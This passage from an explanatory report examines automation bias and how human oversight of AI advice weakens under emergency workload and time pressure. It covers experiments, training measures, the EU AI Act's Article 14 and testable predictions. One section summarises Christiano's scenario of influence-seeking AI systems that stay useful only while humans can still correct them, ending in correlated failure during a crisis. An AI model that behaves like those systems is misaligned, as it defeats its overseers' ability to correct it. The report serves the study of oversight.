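Designers can also make checking easier, for example by having the machine describe the situation instead of recommending an action. Sarter and Schroeder tested both designs in 2001 with pilots who had to deal with ice on the aircraft in a simulator. One display told them where the ice was, while another also told them what to do about it. Both helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and the display that recommended an action did more harm. A pilot whose aid only describes the problem still has to decide what to do, which gives her a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

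Another choice is how much of the machine's reasoning to show, which researchers call transparency. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of drone for each mission. They used the aid more accurately when the display showed more of its reasoning, and less accurately when they had only 12 seconds. The more transparent display did not reduce the loss of accuracy under time pressure, perhaps because explanations take time to read.

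Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, show where the benefit came from in a similar task that allowed 25 seconds for each decision. Their 131 students each completed 100 missions with a plain display and 100 with one that showed the aid's calculations. The aid was right 75 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were visible on the detailed display. For example, a symbol was missing when the aid had not allowed for rain.

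| | Plain display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the aid's choice when it was right | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected the aid's choice when it was wrong | 72% | 73% |

The detailed display produced about four more correct decisions in every 100, nearly all because people accepted good advice more often. It did almost nothing to stop them accepting bad advice, although the evidence was on the screen. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always examine such information closely enough to test the advice. They may find a detailed explanation convincing without checking it.

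The same experiment tested confidence displays. For about half of the students, the aid labelled each choice "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", which they knew meant 90 or 60 per cent sure. These students rejected 74 per cent of the wrong choices labelled "somewhat confident" and 64 per cent of those labelled "highly confident". But they also rejected more of the correct choices labelled "somewhat confident", so overall they did no better than students who saw no labels.

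Earlier results are mixed. McGuirl and Sarter found that pilots who saw an icing aid's changing confidence showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many who saw it simply disagreed with the aid whenever its confidence was low, even though the aid was sometimes right. Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from several kinds of confidence display in a task where people judged which colour of dot was more common.

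A confidence display saves time when the program reports lower confidence on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. It is most dangerous when the program is wrong but reports high confidence, which happens if criminals learn to make a stolen transfer look like a house purchase. The payments reviewer would then spend her few spare seconds on low-confidence transfers and let the thefts through because the program's recommendations to release them had high confidence scores.

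### Making people think first

Some designs try to make people reason before they accept advice by requiring an answer before the advice appears, delaying the advice, or showing it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that such designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary AI explanations did, but that participants liked them least.

In an emergency, they can delay decisions by much more than the time they add to each check. Suppose the company adds a compulsory 30 seconds of thinking to each of the payments team's five-minute checks. The four reviewers can then handle about 44 decisions an hour instead of 48. If 40 decisions arrive every hour, the average time a customer waits for a decision to be checked rises from 7.5 minutes to 16.5, according to the queueing formula from the previous section.

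In the crisis hour, the reviewer has 15 seconds for each transfer, so a compulsory 10-second pause would leave her five seconds to open the account. She might use the pause well if the account details were already on the screen, but with only one line to look at, she would mostly be waiting. A first answer given in a few seconds may also be little better than a guess, and the face-matching experiment suggests that people give up guesses easily.

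Forced thinking therefore makes more sense for a few decisions than for all of them. A company could require employees to give their own answer first only for transfers that exceed a certain sum or can't be reversed. A naval officer facing an aircraft that may be about to attack doesn't have time for this, so he has to decide in advance which one or two readings he must always check.

### Training pilots for surprise

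Pilots face the same problem when automation returns control to them without warning. Airlines have traditionally trained them on familiar emergencies in a predictable order, but the stall experiment described earlier suggests that this prepares them poorly for real emergencies. Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots in a simulator. One group practised faults in a predictable way, and the other practised varied, unpredictable faults. The second group did better when a surprising situation later required them to apply what they had learned.

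Varied practice also addresses the weakness of overlearning. People who train on several faults have to work out which one they are facing each time, instead of learning a single response to the same fault. The payments reviewer's training would include cases where the program is right, cases where it is wrong and cases where it gives no advice, and she wouldn't always be able to tell the answer from the payee's name.

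Another approach teaches pilots a short routine for the moments after a surprise. Landman and colleagues tested one with four steps: calm down, observe, outline and lead. The pilots found it useful and their later decisions improved, but there were signs that it could distract them from the most urgent problem. The routine adds a task when pilots already have too many, so a pilot whose aircraft is stalling should lower the nose before starting it.

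### Ranking the measures

The table orders the measures by how well researchers have tested them under stress or surprise, and then by whether they made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Only stress exposure training has much evidence from people whom researchers deliberately put under stress, so it ranks first by that test. But, like some of the other measures, it has no evidence about its effect on checking.

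| Measure | Evidence under stress or surprise | Effect on checking or on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stress exposure training | Better performance in laboratory tests and in one stressful real flight | Not measured |
| Varied, unpredictable practice | Better responses to a surprise in a flight simulator | Not measured |
| Experiencing the aid's failures | None; students had side tasks | More checking and fewer wrong diagnoses followed |
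| Explaining the errors people make | None; students were busy steering | Fewer false directives followed, but as many unannounced events missed |
| Accountability for accuracy | None; simulated flying | Less automation bias in one study; a written reminder did nothing in another |
| Having to think first | None; costs time | Less over-reliance when people were not in a hurry |
| Showing the aid's reasoning | Time pressure only, which did as much harm as before | More good advice accepted, hardly any more bad advice rejected |
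| Showing the aid's confidence | Pilots in simulated icing, with no confirmed stress | Mixed |
| A second person who is also busy | None | No improvement |

For an employer who cared only about checking in ordinary conditions, experience of the aid's failures would come first instead, and stress exposure training would drop off the list until someone measured its effect.

The two kinds of training are easy to combine, because the last phase of stress exposure training is a simulation that the trainer controls. The payments company could have its program make mistakes during the hardest rounds, including some that the reviewer could catch with a three-second look at the payee's name. It could then record whether she looked, what she remembered seeing and what she decided. Comparing her with a colleague who had trained on the same rounds with a faultless program would show whether the mistakes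 made the difference. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

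## What the evidence predicts for human oversight of AI at the peak of an emergency

How much an employer should spend on such training depends on how badly oversight would fail without it. One pessimistic argument, with AI as the adviser, has five steps:

1. An emergency brings more decisions, shorter deadlines and stress.
2. Under these pressures, people accept more automated advice.
3. They also catch less of the advice that is wrong.
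4. AI advice is wrong more often when conditions are new, and wrong in the same way in many places.
5. Uncaught errors therefore peak when they cost most.

The experiments and accidents described so far are evidence about people, so they are relevant only to the first three steps. The fourth step is a claim about machines and needs separate evidence.

### Christiano's version of the worry

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential version of this worry in AI safety. It describes a society that has handed much of its work to machine-learning systems, some of which seek influence for themselves. Those that do gain most by being useful as long as people can correct failures. Catastrophe comes when people could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together.

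"What failure looks like" predicts that an unrecoverable AI catastrophe would probably begin during a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In this scenario, a few systems fail in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike their training and fail too. Frightened people would probably add to the damage with failures of their own.

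Christiano gives no data for his scenario and says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. The five-step argument does not depend on such systems. It requires only ordinary programs that make the same mistake and overseers who miss it. Christiano also warns that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. A good safety record on ordinary days would then be weak evidence about a crisis.

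### More decisions and less time

The alarm flood at Milford Haven is good evidence that an emergency can give people many more decisions to make and less time for each. Emergency doctors face a milder form of this every day. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes these doctors' use of mental shortcuts to time pressure, poor access to information and a larger number of decisions.

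But stress, time pressure and heavy workload do not always occur together. An epidemic can threaten a country for months, which gives hospitals time to postpone routine operations and bring in staff. A power cut can set off many alarms in a control room without frightening anyone. The argument therefore applies best to emergencies that develop within minutes or hours, before anyone can add reviewers.

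### Do people accept more advice?

The best evidence for the second step is that Army aviators accepted more offers of automation when they felt busier. In Rosbach's study, pathologists also gave an AI system somewhat more weight when they worked under a countdown. Stress and threat, by contrast, have sometimes increased reliance and sometimes reduced it.

Two experiments that Mastrianni and colleagues review suggest why time pressure has mixed effects. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with more time moved further from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more likely to accept it. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to their starting point. This suggests that a deadline raises reliance when the advice comes first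 and lowers it when the person has already decided.

Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment fits the second half of that account. They tested 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, participants heard a spoken report of about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In six cases, a simulated AI system summarized the findings during the report and gave two recommendations at the end. Three of these 12 recommendations were wrong.

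Clinicians were right in about 56 per cent of decisions without AI and roughly two thirds of those with recommendations. But when they had chosen wrongly and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched only 15 times and kept the wrong answer 51 times. When they had chosen correctly and then saw a wrong recommendation, they switched twice and kept the right answer 29 times. Twelve clinicians ignored the recommendations altogether.

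These clinicians were good at resisting bad advice but also failed to use much of the good advice. The recommendations may also have improved accuracy less than it seems. In cases where a recommendation was due to appear, the answers clinicians settled on beforehand were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in cases with only the AI's summary, although the displays were alike up to that point. Some of the difference could be chance. Everyone worked to a deadline, so the experiment shows how experts treated an imperfect aid under time pressure but not whether the pressure changed their behaviour.

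*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators deciding whether to attack. They had either 15 seconds or 4 seconds for each decision, and made it with or without a recommendation from an AI. In morally difficult scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but might harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allies.

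Participants attacked in 60 per cent of the difficult scenarios. Salatino and colleagues report that neither the deadline nor the AI had an effect on how often people attacked, although they had predicted that hurried participants would rely more on the AI. Participants did feel less responsible when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their ratings averaged 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with a 15-second deadline and 71 with a 4-second one.

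The researchers take the lower ratings as support for the idea that time pressure encourages over-reliance. But they did not report how often participants followed the AI's recommendations, and the share of attacks could stay the same even if many decisions changed in both directions. The ratings still matter because Skitka linked the feeling they measure to commission errors.

### Do people catch fewer errors?

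Parasuraman's volunteers missed many of a machine's failures only when they had other tasks to do, which is strong evidence that workload increases reliance on automation. Salatino and colleagues report that people under time pressure in Tatasciore and Loft's drone experiment also detected fewer of the aid's errors. But in Rosbach's experiment, a countdown did not make pathologists abandon correct judgements more often.

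A more awkward objection is that people miss many of an AI's errors when there is no emergency. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

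About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given the flawed advice scored an average of 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

These doctors had more than 12 minutes for each case, so the trial is evidence about bad advice but not about emergencies. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap between groups could come from one group losing the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline.

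In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. In one of their three experiments, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Accurate advice made up for the accuracy lost to the deadline, while faulty advice lowered accuracy with or without the deadline. If people catch few errors in calm conditions, an emergency can reduce their checking only a little further.

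Experts may resist over-reliance better than the students and online volunteers in most experiments. Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience, so those with more than 15 years' experience relied on it about 0.18 less than those with under five, other things equal. But pathologists also relied on it more when they felt confident in the answer they had reached with its help. Long experience also reduced over-reliance among the mammogram readers but did not eliminate it.

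### Are machines worse in new conditions, and wrong together?

Rosbach and colleagues provide a small example of the fourth step because they used a real AI system. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others. The pathologists' task was otherwise the same. The researchers attribute the system's many large errors to differences between the collections.

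A program built for one job on one set of images may be unusually fragile, and a general model trained on far more varied data might perform better. Some emergencies are also common in the data, such as floods on a river that floods every spring. The claim is strongest when someone is trying to fool the program, as the criminals attacking the payments company would be.

There is evidence from forecasting that different AI systems make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82.

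Those figures probably overstate the problem. Two models that answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it did not. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect questions that were hard for anybody. Some of the events may also have been in the models' training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree, and that the answer changes with the models and questions chosen.

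Dung and Mai (2025) argue that several layers of protection help only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances, which matters for safeguards that use one AI to check another. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial with 72 doctors, a traffic light beside each of ChatGPT's recommendations showed a rating averaged from three language models of different families. Half of the recommendations contained errors planted by the researchers. The light and a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy together raised the doctors' scores by 7.6 points. But because researchers had written the errors, there was no reason to expect the three models to make the same ones. The light might well stay green for a mistake that all the models make.

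### How current AI differs from the older aids

Most of the aids in earlier experiments reported that a gauge was red or that a bag contained a weapon. A language model writes paragraphs, which may persuade people because they are well written, even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but untested in the medical studies it covers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) offers some support from outside medicine. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong.

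The same model can also answer questions about drug doses, contracts and evacuation routes. An overseer can learn over months how often a fire alarm is false, but she may have no idea how often a general model is wrong about something she has never asked it.

The AI is often right, though, and sometimes more accurate than the person overseeing it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76 per cent, doctors without one scored 74, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. By the accuracy rule, a hurried doctor should usually follow such an adviser. However, a written case already contains the facts that a doctor in an emergency would have to find.

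Checking a diagnosis or a page of legal advice takes far longer than glancing at a gauge, so older experiments may understate how many errors get through on an ordinary day and overstate how many more get through in an emergency.

### How much each step contributes

The number of uncaught errors is the number of recommendations, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of wrong ones that people miss. If an emergency quadrupled the number of recommendations, doubled the share that are wrong and raised the share of wrong ones that people miss from 50 to 75 per cent, uncaught errors would rise twelvefold.

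| | Ordinary day | Emergency | Emergency, with people as careful as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Wrong ones that people miss | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors | 10 | 120 | 80 |

In this example, errors would rise eightfold even if the emergency had no effect on anyone's care. Its psychological effects increase them by a further half. With real figures, those effects could account for a larger or smaller share of the rise, but the conclusion can hold despite considerable doubt about stress if volume and the machine's error rate both rise.

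The AI could be most useful in the same hour that its uncaught errors peak, so the peak alone is not a reason to switch it off. If hurried people working alone got 10 per cent of the 4,000 decisions wrong, they would make 400 errors, compared with 120 with the AI.

It also matters whether the 120 errors share a cause. If the payments program releases every theft that looks like a house purchase, an auditor who finds one can quickly find the others and perhaps recover the money. But if every ambulance service in a region follows the same wrong advice to send patients to one hospital, the damage may be much greater than from the same number of unrelated mistakes.

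### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include programs that prioritize emergency calls or patients in emergency care, but the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. Providers must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also let overseers stay aware that they may tend to rely too much on the system's recommendations.

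These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

Article 14 does not directly address overload, as it sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Regulators could still interpret it as requiring such limits, because oversight has to suit the context in which people use the system. Article 26 also requires organizations that use these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and "support" could include enough colleagues.

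Awareness of the problem may not help much on its own, since the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with bad advice. The power to stop the system is also less useful in an emergency, when people are often badly placed to take over.

For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is the closest Article 14 comes to a staffing rule. Each match would take twice the work, so a team could handle only half as many in a surge, unless the law allowed an exception.

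### Predictions that could fail

Organizations that log how people review AI output could test much of this argument. They could define a surge as an hour in which each reviewer gets at least twice the usual number of recommendations. The thresholds below are judgements based on the evidence above, and researchers should set their own before looking at the data.

The attention account predicts that people will shorten their checks before they run out of time. A team that is normally busy 40 per cent of the time can absorb a doubling of its work without shortening any check, but the median check should still get at least a fifth shorter. If checks get shorter only once the team runs out of hours, the lack of time is enough to explain the change.

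The share of recommendations that people reject should fall by at least a quarter where accepting takes one click and rejecting takes work, and should rise where dismissing an alert is easier than acting on it. This prediction is wrong if the share moves in the same direction in both kinds of system.

Reviewers can catch a smaller share of errors during a surge even if their override rate stays the same. Suppose they override 1 per cent of recommendations both before and during the surge, always correctly, while the share of wrong recommendations rises from 2 to 4 per cent. They then catch a quarter of the errors instead of half. To detect this decline, an organization needs to know which recommendations are wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether its overseers notice.

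In drills with planted errors, the share that people catch should fall by at least a quarter during a surge, for example from 60 to 45 per cent. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 170 planted errors in calm periods and 170 in surges, far more than most experiments have used. An organization running these drills would need to stop the errors before they took effect and vary them so that reviewers did not learn to recognize them.

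Fear without extra work should have no consistent effect on how much automated advice people accept. If a drill raises the stakes but leaves the deadlines and the number of decisions unchanged, the average share of advice accepted should change by less than five percentage points in either direction. A large, repeated shift would show that threat matters more than the present evidence suggests, but a small study that failed to find one would not confirm the prediction.

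Time pressure should make people agree with more of the AI's errors if they see its advice before answering, and switch to its errors less often if they answer first. This prediction is wrong if time pressure affects both groups in the same direction.

Uncaught errors during a new kind of emergency should also have fewer distinct causes than those on ordinary days. An auditor could test this by comparing equal-sized samples of uncaught errors from the two periods. If the emergency errors have just as many causes, that would be evidence against the idea that many systems fail together.

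Reviewers should continue to make shorter checks after the surge ends if they keep their hurried habits, as the students in the New Mexico experiment did. A team's median checking time should then still be below its old level a week after the volume returns to normal. If it recovers by the next morning, the habit was weaker than that experiment implies.
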